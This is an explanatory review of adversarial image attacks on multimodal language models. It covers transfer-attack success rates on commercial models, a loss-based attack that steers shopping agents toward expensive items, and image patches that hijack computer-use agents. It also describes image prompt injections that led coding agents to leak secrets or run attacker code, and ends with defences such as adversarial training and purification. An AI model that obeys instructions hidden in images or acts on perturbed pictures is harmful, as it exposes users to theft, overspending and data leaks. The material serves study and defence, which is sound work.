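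O-Attack belongs to a family of methods that differ mostly in what they compare. M-Attack, published in 2025, compares random crops of the two pictures, and FOA-Attack also matches small patches. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPCAttack, which adds encoders trained differently from CLIP. O-Attack compares the pictures at several of an encoder's late layers instead of only the last, and uses captions of both pictures to guide the search.

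An attacker has to make a new image for each pair of pictures. O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card.

### Success rates on commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack and earlier methods on ten commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged that the descriptions of the altered picture and the target broadly matched.

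| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders as surrogates, so O-Attack's advantage comes from its search, not from better surrogates.

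Other teams' results for the older methods are often close to these. For M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured 42.1% in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured 42.5% in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Results for MPCAttack on the same model differed more, with Jia and colleagues measuring 62.1% and Nie and colleagues 76.7%. A ten-point difference between methods tested in separate studies may therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

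The altered images also made models worse at answering specific questions. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models about the original content of 300 pictures. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% with the unaltered pictures to 16.1% with the versions altered by O-Attack.

Attacks succeed much more often when the perturbation limit is higher. Against six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded on 47.7% of pairs with a limit of 8/255, 67.3% with 12/255 and 81.4% with 16/255. FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues' method, had an average success rate of 4.0% across three models with a limit of 4/255. Nie and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but they measured the size of the changes and did not test whether people notice them.

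#### Newer models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA, their successor to FOA-Attack, on five newer models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each.

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

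On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA had an average success rate of 75.0%. OpenAI's models account for much of the difference, since the method succeeded on 67.2% of pairs on GPT-5.4 and 69.6% on GPT-5.5. Google's models did not become harder to fool, with a rate of 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

MPCAttack, which several teams have tested, has succeeded less often on newer GPT models but more often on newer Claude models. Li and colleagues reported success rates of 88.0% on GPT-5 and 8.2% on Claude 3.5. Jia and colleagues later measured 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and at most 31.5% on the GPT-5.6 models, but 62.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68.3% on Claude Opus 5. The studies used different images and judging methods, but these differences are probably not enough to explain such large changes in opposite directions. The companies do not publish the details of their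 image encoders, so outsiders cannot tell what caused the changes.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports the highest success rates, up to 93% without querying the target model and up to 97% with queries, in tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the best results, not averages, so they do not show that the method is better than O-Attack or IAU-FOA.

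#### More reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning gave no consistent protection. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. Both rates are whole percentages, so the test may have used about 100 pictures, in which case the six-point difference could be chance. The result is better evidence that reasoning doesn't help than that it makes the attack more likely to succeed.

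Yuan and colleagues found much the same with FRA-Attack on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% |

They suggest that the attack distorts the visual information before reasoning begins. If the language model receives features of cats and bedding instead of a butterfly, longer reasoning will not recover the butterfly.

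### What counts as a success

To score an attack, researchers ask the target model to caption the altered picture and the unaltered target picture. A second language model, often GPT-4o, reads the two captions without seeing the pictures and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. Most of these studies count a score above 0.5 as a success. Jia and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5, which could raise their success rates slightly if the second model tends to give round numbers.

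Under the judge's instructions, a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means the captions share only a general theme. From 0.5 to 0.7, they have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. From 0.7 to 0.8, the core meaning also agrees, and from 0.8 to 0.9 the captions are closely related. A score of 1 means they are nearly identical. The judge is also instructed to ignore wording and minor details.

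In one example, Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble one of sheep in a grassy field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. This caption could pass at the 0.5 threshold because it has the right subject, even though the target has no truck or boat. For a different pair of images, another model named the target's boats and water but called the image distorted and glitched, which might warn a user that something was wrong.

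The usual threshold therefore tests whether the model names the intended subject. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, show how much the results change under stricter thresholds. The table gives success rates for their method, PRAF-Attack. The last column is the average across the four models shown plus Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.6.

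| Score must exceed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 30.5% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the rate was 20.6% on GPT-4o and ranged from 11.4% to 39.5% on six open models. Nie and colleagues also varied the threshold for O-Attack, and the rates for many models approached zero at the strictest settings.

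An attack may score a low rate at 0.9 even if it conveyed the target, because a model may describe the same photograph differently each time, mentioning the cats' colour once and the blanket the next. Captioning the unaltered target twice with each model and scoring the two captions against each other would show how high a score an attack could realistically reach.

Lower thresholds have the opposite problem. At 0.3, FRA-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 rises from 44.5% to 75.4%, but the captions may share little more than a theme. Results for AttackVLM, an older and much weaker method, help show how many matches occur by chance. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 12 models in standard mode, and at 0.5 it succeeded on at most 1% of pairs on 11 of them, so chance matches are normally rare. The exception was Gemma 3, where it scored 16.0% at 0.5 and 54.0% at 0.3, so some apparent successes on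 that model probably had nothing to do with the attack.

Yuan and colleagues also checked the results without a judge, by counting how many of the target's keywords appeared in a caption. Success rates fell as they required any keyword, then most, then all. Like the judge's scores, this suggests that the attacks convey a picture's main subject more reliably than its details.

The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to hide an object only needs the model to stop mentioning it. Li and colleagues tested this untargeted attack by comparing captions of the altered and original pictures. MPCAttack succeeded on 99.2% of pictures on GPT-5 and 66.7% on Claude 3.5, compared with 88.0% and 8.2% when the caption had to match a chosen target. The 66.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a method that almost never worked as a targeted attack also succeeded on 36.1%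 of pictures on that model.

### Why false pictures transfer better than commands

These success rates seem to conflict with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose images made open models comply with harmful requests but almost never transferred. Scoring explains part of the difference, because a caption only has to name roughly the right subject, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required a reply that was both harmful and useful. But scoring cannot explain all of it, because PRAF-Attack still succeeded on 17.7% to 54.3% of pairs on closed models when the similarity had to exceed 0.8. Safety training is unlikely to explain the rest, since it did not slow Schaeffer and colleagues' attack on open models.

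#### Shared meaning

A more promising explanation is that image encoders trained on similar data represent the same pictures as similar. Their coordinates may differ, but each encoder places a photograph of cats near other photographs of cats. The attacker defines the goal with a target picture, which each encoder maps to a point in its own coordinates. A perturbation that adds evidence of cats and bedding to the butterfly image can therefore move it towards the target in every encoder.

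A command has no such common reference point, because the attacker defines it by the words that one complete model should produce. The image may therefore depend on unusual visual tokens, and developers have no reason to train different models to treat those tokens alike.

Nie and colleagues found some evidence of shared meaning by comparing encoders on 1,000 captioned photographs. They used CKA, which Gupta and colleagues had applied to language models, to measure how similarly the encoders arrange the same inputs. The late layers of their CLIP surrogates resembled those of the encoders in two open target models, LLaVA v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and the closest match was not always at the final layer. Adding several late visual layers to one version of their search raised its average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%.

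Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different method. When they used only the last layer, average success on five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. Both results suggest that what transfers is not confined to an encoder's final output.

The effect of using more surrogates also fits this explanation. If encoders represent the meaning of pictures in similar ways, attacking several at once should favour the parts of a perturbation that work on all of them. Yuan and colleagues compared using three CLIP encoders as surrogates with using one.

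| Model | Three surrogates | One surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 14.0% |

O-Attack depended less on the number of surrogates, but its average success rate still fell from 81.4% with three to 60.0% with one. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight models at once with image commands and still saw no transfer to models outside the group. This contrast is probably the best evidence that encoders process pictures more similarly than complete models process commands.

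However, researchers cannot compare their surrogates directly with the encoders in commercial models, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a high CKA score does not guarantee transfer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show that ten encoders attend to noticeably different parts of the same picture, so encoders that identify the same subject may rely on different evidence. Their attack tries to account for this by covering parts of a picture and observing how a model's answers change.

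#### Similar training

How much the agreement between encoders depends on similar training is less clear. MPCAttack combines CLIP with InternVL3, which was trained to answer questions about images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. It averaged 63.4% on four closed models, compared with 47.7% for FOA-Attack. Li and colleagues argue that each kind of training captures different aspects of a picture, so a perturbation that works on all three models depends less on any one of them.

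This suggests that encoders can represent a picture's meaning in similar ways even if they learned it differently. But MPCAttack also changed how the search uses captions and combines the encoders, so the extra surrogates may not explain all of the improvement. The extra surrogates are also not essential, since O-Attack achieved higher rates using only CLIP encoders. A clearer test would be to train encoders by the same method on different collections of pictures and measure how well attacks transfer between them.

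#### A faint copy of the target

The perturbations may also work partly because they contain a faint version of the target picture. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, they saw outlines of objects from the target. Some models' captions mixed the two pictures. After the team altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, Gemini described a duck superimposed on a colourful, toy-like structure.

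A faint drawing of the target could transfer to any model that recognises ordinary pictures, even if its encoder had little else in common with the surrogates. Such perturbations would also be more readable than the patterns that fooled earlier classifiers, at least after amplification. Researchers could test this by blending a weak copy of the target into the source, within the same limit but without gradient search. If that worked nearly as well, the success of these attacks would be weak evidence of hidden similarities between encoders.

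#### Evidence about commands

The other half of the explanation, that models represent commands in images differently, has less direct support. The studies by Schaeffer, Gupta and their colleagues suggest that models diverge at the connector, but neither compared a false picture with a command under the same conditions.

Researchers could test this directly by making both kinds of image with the same surrogates and perturbation limit, then trying them on the same unseen models. If the explanation is right, adding surrogates should make the false pictures succeed more often but barely improve the commands' success.

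## What an attacker could gain from deployed multimodal systems

A model that mistakes a butterfly for a person in bed does harm only if someone relies on its answer. Companies now use vision-language models to moderate content, buy goods and operate computers, where a wrong answer can cost money or expose private data. The argument that attackers could misuse unreadable patterns against these systems assumes that the systems react to the patterns, that outsiders can find ones that work on closed models, that people and filters miss them, and that they give attackers something simpler methods do not. The last premise is the weakest, because plain text in an image can often do the same job with far less work.

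### From a model to a deployed system

Tests on commercial models leave little doubt that they react to unreadable perturbations, but a product usually contains more than a model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection system as a series of layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling one model may achieve nothing.

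This objection is weaker for an agent. If the same vision-language model reads the screen and decides where to click, the agent will act on the model's mistakes unless another part of the system checks them.

An attacker can easily make an altered image using surrogate models, but finding out whether it works can be harder. Facebook's system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which attempt failed or why. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, and concludes that real attackers typically begin by finding a way to query the model without limit. In one case, researchers used information about a detector made by the security company Proofpoint to train a proxy model, then used white-box methods on the proxy to design inputs that evaded the detector.

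An attacker needs only an account to get that feedback from commercial vision-language models. A dishonest seller could test a picture on several popular models before putting it online, but would not know which model a particular customer's agent used or what other checks that agent applied.

Adversarial images that make a model misidentify an image's subject often transfer to closed models, but those that make it follow a command almost never do. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed a black-box attacker and 16 assumed a white-box one, but these figures don't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

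Transfer matters less when a company builds its product on an open model. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that a team at Florida International University nearly doubled the number of harmful responses with altered images. The team's tests included BLIP-2, and it warned that small businesses often use small models of this kind. The concern is reasonable, but BLIP-2 is mainly a research model, and the article gives no example of a business that was attacked. The result also casts further doubt on Liu and Lao's suggestion that BLIP-2's design protects it from such images.

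### Shopping agents that ignore the price

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026), one of the most detailed studies of an agent, considers a merchant who wants shopping agents to pick an expensive product when the customer has asked for the cheapest. It assumes that the merchant can alter the product's picture but not the shop's software or other sellers' pictures.

The experiment used 200 simulated shopping pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each page offered a cheap item ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). The agent received a screenshot and an instruction such as "buy cheapest", and the attack succeeded if the agent chose the expensive item. The perturbation covered only that item's picture and changed no pixel value by more than 8/255.

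#### How the search works

The search minimises the sum of two losses,

L = L_action + 1.5 · L_dec.

The first, L_action, is small when the surrogate models give a high probability to the screen coordinates of the expensive item. The second makes the item's picture look like a cheap product to the image encoder:

L_dec = 1 − cos(e_adv, e_cheap) + 0.5 · cos(e_adv, e_orig).

Here e_orig is the embedding of the original picture, e_adv is the embedding of the altered picture, and e_cheap is the average embedding of 500 pictures of cheap goods, such as pens and plastic containers. When the attack uses several surrogate models, the search sums this loss over their encoders.

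Suppose a picture of a luxury watch starts with a similarity of 0.4 to the cheap goods. Its similarity to itself is 1, so L_dec is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A perturbation that raises its similarity to the cheap goods to 0.7 and lowers its similarity to the original picture to 0.6 reduces L_dec to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A person still sees a luxury watch, but the encoder now places it closer to pens and plastic containers.

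#### Results

The white-box attack succeeded on 82% of pages against Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent that used the open model Qwen-VL-Chat. The agent chose the expensive item on 4% of unaltered pages and on 7% of pages with random noise in the picture. The attack succeeded on 45% of pages when it used only L_action and on 39% when it used only L_dec.

Qian and Kang then tried the pictures on three closed models. They compared the pictures with two visible attacks, a "Best Deal" label and a pop-up.

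| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Perturbation, one surrogate | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Perturbation, two surrogates | 41% | 39% | 35% |

The surrogate in the fourth row is Qwen-VL. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with Qwen-VL alone, 16% with LLaVA-1.6 alone, and 41% with both. Adding two more surrogates raised the rate only to 45%. Writing "Best Deal" on the picture would have worked better for the merchant than an attack using a single surrogate.

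The improvement from a second surrogate fits the earlier evidence that averaging over encoders favours patterns they share. The two losses may transfer differently. L_action targets an exact answer, much like the image commands that failed to transfer, while L_dec changes what the picture seems to show. If that difference affects transfer, L_dec probably accounts for most of the success on closed models, but this is a guess because Qian and Kang did not test the two losses separately on those models.

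#### What the agents may have misunderstood

Qian and Kang read the agents' written reasoning in successful attacks. In 45% of these cases, the agent acknowledged the high price but still treated the item as good value, for example by calling a $499 product "the basic option". In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it matched the wrong price to the item. They warn that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

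They also found that the share of Qwen-VL's attention going to visual tokens rose from 0.32 to 0.58, while the share going to the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is consistent with their view that the altered picture distracts the model from the price, but it does not prove that the change in attention caused the choice.

Confusion is a simpler possible explanation for the results on closed models. Each page offered two items, so an agent that could no longer match prices to items would choose the expensive one about half the time. The 41% success rate on GPT-4o is compatible with this, so it does not show that the attack made the model misidentify the expensive item as cheap. The 82% on Mobile-Agent-v2 is too high for that explanation. The distinction may not matter to a merchant, because confused agents would still buy more of the expensive product.

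#### How far the result applies to real shops

Qian and Kang call their study a controlled benchmark. To compute L_action, the attacker needs to know where the product will appear on the customer's screen. A real merchant often cannot know this, because search results change and other sellers add products. L_dec does not depend on the product's position, so the 39% it achieved alone may be a better guide to what a merchant could do against a known open model.

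The closed models also had a simpler task than a real agent. They saw one screenshot and returned one click position, whereas a real agent may open the product page, use other tools and correct its own errors. Qian and Kang say that their figures are not estimates of how often a complete purchase would go wrong. All three closed models date from 2024.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the image encoder. In a small additional test, it fell from 82% with CLIP to 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. An agent that had only the screenshot chose the expensive item 82% of the time, compared with 52% for one that also received the page's underlying code, which contains prices as text. Agents that received only the code still chose it 13% of the time. Pixels should not affect these agents, so ordinary errors may explain some of the reported successes.

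The wording of the request also mattered. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 68% of the time when the customer set a strict limit of $50, 91% when they asked for a "budget-friendly" item and 95% when they asked for "the best deal". The last two figures are harder to interpret because an expensive item can be a good deal, and Qian and Kang do not report how often the agents chose the expensive item for these requests when the picture was unaltered.

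### Patches that control a computer

A shopping agent can waste a customer's money, but an agent that operates a whole computer may also have access to files, messages and passwords. These agents repeatedly take a screenshot, decide what to do, and send a click or command. In *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a small patch of the screen to make an agent carry out harmful actions. An attacker could place the patch in a desktop background or a social media post.

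The patches worked with different user requests and screen layouts. This makes them more practical than a perturbation computed for one screen, because the attacker does not need to know what the user will ask for or which other windows are open. The user can also trigger the attack with a harmless request.

The attackers computed these patches with the parameters of open models. Image commands rarely transfer between models, so a patch would probably fail on an agent built on an unrelated closed model. Systems that run a known open model without changing it are the most exposed.

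### Whether anyone would notice

A perturbation kept within a set limit can still be noticed. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) separate three requirements for black-box attacks on image classifiers: the altered image has to survive compression, escape automatic detection and escape human inspection. Existing methods tended to meet one requirement at the expense of the others, so a high success rate in a test of one is weak evidence that the attack would be practical.

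In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed people real phishing pages that had evaded a company's detector. Some fooled most participants, while others were easy to spot. These pages used visible changes, which suggests that an attacker does not always need invisible ones to deceive both software and people.

When an agent processes an image, there may be no person looking at it. People use shopping agents to avoid inspecting every product, and programmers who review code may skip an attached picture. A customer would probably still notice a $500 charge for a $20 item, but data theft leaves no such obvious sign.

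This makes it easier to get a perturbation past people, but it also gives an attacker less reason to use one, because if nobody looks at a picture, the attacker can write visible text on it instead.

### Readable text in images

An attacker can mislead CLIP simply by writing the wrong label on an object. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. They called this a typographic attack. They had found that some units in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so the word alone could provide strong evidence for the wrong class.

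An attacker can mislead CLIP with words written on paper, without access to the model's gradients or parameters. This works because the writing in CLIP's training pictures often names what the picture shows.

Newer models can follow sentences as well as recognise labels, so text in a picture can also act as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested it on medical images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, published in *Nature Communications*. They added text, sometimes in tiny or faint letters, that told models to overlook signs of disease. They ran 594 attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all four were vulnerable.

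Fewer people handle a hospital image than a web page, so an attacker would first need a way to alter it. Outside files reach coding agents more easily. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (July 2026) described a demonstration in which an instruction in a PNG file led some coding agents to expose secrets. The same Claude Sonnet model obeyed the instruction in two coding tools and refused in a third, so the result depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

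A model can also read text that is nearly invisible to people. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports a demonstration by the security company DeepKeep in which a picture that looked blank contained an instruction in text of this kind. Anyone who makes the words visible should be able to read them, as with white text on a white page.

Ordinary web pages can mislead current agents. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time.

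### When an unreadable pattern would be worth the effort

Readable attacks have large practical advantages over perturbations. An attacker can write one in minutes, change it after a failure, and expect it to work on many models because developers train all of them to read text. A perturbation takes more skill to make and may stop working when a company changes its image encoder.

The shopping study is one of the few that directly compare perturbations with readable text. On GPT-4o, the perturbation made with two surrogates succeeded about twice as often as the "Best Deal" label (41% against 19%). But Qian and Kang optimised the perturbation and not the label. An attacker who tried fifty messages might find one that worked much better, so the study does not show how well readable text can do.

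An unreadable pattern could still give an attacker an advantage over visible text in some situations. A filter can extract the text from an image and look for instructions, but a perturbation that makes a watch resemble cheap goods to a model contains no text to extract. A model trained to refuse suspicious commands also has no command to refuse, and it does not detect that its description of the picture is wrong. The user may also look at the picture, so a seller would prefer a clean product photograph to one covered in writing.

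An attacker could use a perturbation to hide a forbidden subject from a content moderation model while leaving it visible to people, or to get someone else's harmless picture blocked.

These advantages apply mainly to false pictures. An attacker who wants an agent to perform a particular action will usually do better with written instructions. The last premise therefore holds for only some aims, such as disguising a product or a forbidden image, and mostly does not hold for taking control of an agent.

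### Evidence from real attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient computations. This suggests that perturbations are not the easiest way to attack deployed systems, since criminals would probably be using them if they were. In their poster, the researchers summarise the wider evidence by writing that actual attackers ["use simple tactics"](#).

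They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most differed from anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found that attackers had exploited a weakness in the detector with evasion techniques that had been known for decades and required no calculation.

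Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 competition they examined, teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. Researchers who measure an attack by its number of queries would rate the winner's method as more efficient, although it may have taken far more human time.

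This evidence is limited because an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a good perturbation is hard to notice. Phishing also differs from attacks on vision-language models, because a phishing page has to persuade a person as well as evade a detector. Apruzzese and colleagues asked in their presentation slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

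Attackers can also search for adversarial inputs by trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Criminals may therefore use such inputs even if the evidence shows that they don't compute gradients.

Later work on phishing has again mostly found attackers using simple methods. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. The detectors did considerably worse on these pages than on the curated collections that researchers normally use. Some pages evaded them by leaving out the company's logo or changing its colour. One had replaced Facebook's lower-case name with capitals in a different font.

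Ji and colleagues also found pages whose logos or screenshots resembled harmless ones in the detectors' internal representations. This comes closest to the attacks that researchers study, but it does not show that anyone searched for the resemblance. Even a missing logo may be the result of careless design rather than an attempt at evasion. Perturbations that Ji and colleagues made themselves fooled several detectors and transferred between them, so a criminal could have used the same method.

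*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little new evidence. One reason it gives is that outsiders normally cannot query such detectors, but this does not apply to chatbots.

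In the cases recorded so far, attackers have evaded deployed models mostly with changes that a person could see and explain. They could switch to changes that people can't see or explain if companies learn to block written instructions while their agents still act on images without checking them, because the easiest method would no longer work.

### Official taxonomies and legal duties

Official guidance covers both unreadable patterns and written instructions, but often separately. NIST's taxonomy treats adversarial examples for classifiers as evasion attacks. For generative models, it distinguishes direct prompting, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in outside material the system takes in. A perturbed product picture has features of both evasion and indirect injection, because it makes the model misperceive the picture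 and reaches the model through someone else's request.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first in its 2026 list for agentic applications. It ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and notes that an injected prompt does not have to be visible or readable to people as long as the model processes it.

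Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Under the article, providers must, where appropriate, address attacks on training data and pre-trained components, as well as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

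Article 15 sets no perturbation limit or maximum attack success rate, so a provider must judge what level of protection suits the system and its risks. It also applies only to the high-risk categories, which would normally include a system that screens job applications but not an agent that buys household goods.

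## Attempts to remove or detect such inputs

A company can train its model to ignore perturbations, clean each input before the model receives it, reject suspicious inputs, or limit the harm a fooled model can do. Some of these defences look strong in published tests, but many of those tests used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises a model's error on each example as it stands. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each example that the perturbation limit allows:

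min_θ Σᵢ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ ε} J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation δᵢ, and the outer minimum is the developer's adjustment of the parameters θ. In practice, developers alternate between the two by attacking the current model with a few gradient steps per picture, then training it on the perturbed pictures with the correct labels. With ten attack steps per picture, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

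The method works on small classifiers but reduces their accuracy on ordinary photographs, by more than four percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The resulting classifier still got 29% of photographs wrong under the stronger attack.

CLIP needs a different objective because so many other systems reuse its encoders. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, describe two earlier attempts to protect the image encoder. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trained it to classify perturbed pictures from one labelled collection. The encoder then did poorly on other collections and made vision-language models that used it less accurate. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no labels:

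min_g Σᵢ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ ε} ‖g₀(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ + δᵢ)‖².

Here g₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and g is the new one. Training keeps g's embedding of a perturbed picture close to g₀'s embedding of the clean picture. A language model that learned to work with the original encoder can therefore use the new one without further training.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. For each caption, they tried a space at 50 random positions and kept the position where it moved the embedding furthest. They then tried 50 random characters there and trained the encoder on the caption with the most damaging one. They had to exclude edits that created a new English word, since a caption that changes from "cat" to "car" should get a different embedding. Without that rule, CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5%.

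The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one version of CLIP. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, or change one character of a news story.

| Encoders with adversarial training | Photographs | Photographs under attack | News stories | News stories under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
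| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

These are large improvements for a loss of at most four points on ordinary photographs. But the perturbation limit is an eighth of the 16/255 that most attacks on commercial models use, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against those attacks. The text results cover misspellings, not triggers or invented words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole tokens, because these often change a sentence's meaning. They also trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who perturbs the picture and its caption together.

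A more robust encoder may also protect a complete vision-language model less than the encoder's own scores suggest. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that the gains in robustness often don't carry over fully to the complete model, and that training such an encoder takes a lot of data and computation.

### Cleaning the input

Many perturbations depend on precise pixel values, so a service can try to disrupt them before the model receives the picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise masks small differences. In diffusion purification, the service adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a generative model trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The perturbation survives if the service adds too little noise, but too much noise destroys real details, which the generative model replaces with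 plausible guesses.

Wang and colleagues tested JPEG compression and a purifier called DiffPure against attacks that make a model describe a picture the attacker has chosen. The table shows average success rates on four open models.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 64.5% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
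| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

Purification worked much better than compression, but newer attacks resisted it better. M-Attack kept less than a quarter of its original success rate, while PRAF-Attack kept almost half. Wang and colleagues think this is because PRAF-Attack changes the broad structure of a picture as well as its fine detail. If a perturbation contains a faint copy of the target, as some of O-Attack's seem to, a purifier may treat that copy as part of the scene and keep it. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, purification was also the best of four methods, but it lowered average success only from 43.25% to 25.83%.

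Results on commercial models vary more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied eight filters to 50 altered pictures and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-5.

| Filter | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
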